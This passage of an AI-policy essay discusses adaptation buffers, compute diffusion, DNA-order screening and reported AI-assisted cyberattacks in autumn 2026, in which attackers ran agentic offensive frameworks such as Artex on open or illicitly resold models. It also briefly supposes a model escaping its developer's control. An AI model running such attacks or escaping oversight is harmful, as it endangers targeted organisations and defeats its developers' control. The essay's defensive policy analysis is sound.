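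Checks on DNA orders have the weakest-link problem described earlier, so they work best if every supplier country requires them. Governments need not control every stage of a biological attack, because someone who gets dangerous advice from a model still has to obtain materials, such as DNA, and carry out difficult laboratory work. An attack on a computer has no such physical stage, so repair matters more.

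### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET and a former OpenAI board member, argues that trying to keep an ability out of most people's hands becomes less practical and more authoritarian as the ability gets cheaper. Governments would have to watch first a few large companies, then thousands of smaller ones, and finally people with ordinary computers. She suggests treating the delay before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" and using it to make society harder to attack.

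Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why such buffers should keep appearing. When AI methods become more efficient, more developers can afford any given ability (the "access effect"), but the leaders can use the same improvement to build better models with the computing power they already have (the "performance effect").

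Suppose a leader has 90 units of computing power and a follower has 10, and better methods triple what each unit can do every year. If a dangerous ability takes 270 of today's units, the leader reaches it after one year and the follower after three. By then, the leader's computing power is worth 2,430 of today's units, so the leader is still well ahead and may have reached new abilities. Real followers catch up faster because they copy methods and buy more chips. Even so, a new danger will probably appear first in the largest developers' models, so governments should test those models first and start preparing as soon as the danger appears.

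However, a better model does not always help the defender. It can find software flaws before an attacker does, but it does not remove an older model's ability to help somebody make a dangerous pathogen. Defenders would need vaccines, protective equipment and ways to detect an outbreak early, all of which take time to produce. A six-month buffer is therefore more useful against attacks that software updates can stop. The buffer is also of little use if a model escapes its developer's control before the ability has spread.

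### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026 tests whether countries use their buffers. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform hacking within months. Software makers responded by fixing far more flaws. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than 1,000 in the previous month.

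On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let AI models plan and carry out the steps of an attack. Developers had built these frameworks for security teams to test their own defenses. Attackers combined them with cheap open models or with other models accessed through illegal resellers. Restricting open-weight releases would therefore have blocked only one of these two sources of models.

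The most common framework was Artex, which was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Compared with people working without them, these frameworks search faster and more thoroughly, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. But they did not exploit new kinds of weaknesses. The NCSC gave the examples of a forgotten key (a password for software) and an unprotected connection between programs, either of which might once have gone unnoticed for years. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* concluded that good security practice would prevent nearly everything the NCSC had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect because the frameworks generate so much activity on a network.

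Other agencies gave similar accounts. On December 1, CISA and partner agencies abroad published guidance on defending against AI hacking frameworks. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) notes that alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany also described familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further.

This supports Toner's view that repairing systems can work even after an ability has spread. It also suggests that more time would not have been enough, because many organizations had ignored the same weaknesses long before AI could exploit them. The NCSC's finding covers only attacks that somebody noticed, and quieter ones might have needed different defenses. The NCSC warned that future frameworks could be harder to detect.

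Defenders also cannot simply give the job to AI. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that the NCSC's David Chismon argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An attacker loses little if an automated attack fails, while a hospital cannot let an AI agent shut down the wrong system. Chismon does not yet consider autonomous defenses mature enough to rely on.

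The timing of official reports also matters when choosing what triggers a treaty. On November 3, British officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the growing number of flaws. Three weeks later, they reported a rise that had begun in September. A treaty triggered by an increase in attacks would have taken effect about two months late. One triggered by model tests could have taken effect before the attacks increased, since AISI had published its measurements of open-weight models' hacking ability in July.

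Governments could use the next buffer better by requiring repairs instead of recommending them. Since 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has ordered civilian federal agencies to fix flaws that attackers are known to exploit, usually within two weeks for newer flaws. Other governments could set similar deadlines for power companies, banks and hospitals. Small hospitals and poorer countries would need money and technical staff to meet them, and providing both would be one of the better uses of a fund for sharing AI's benefits.
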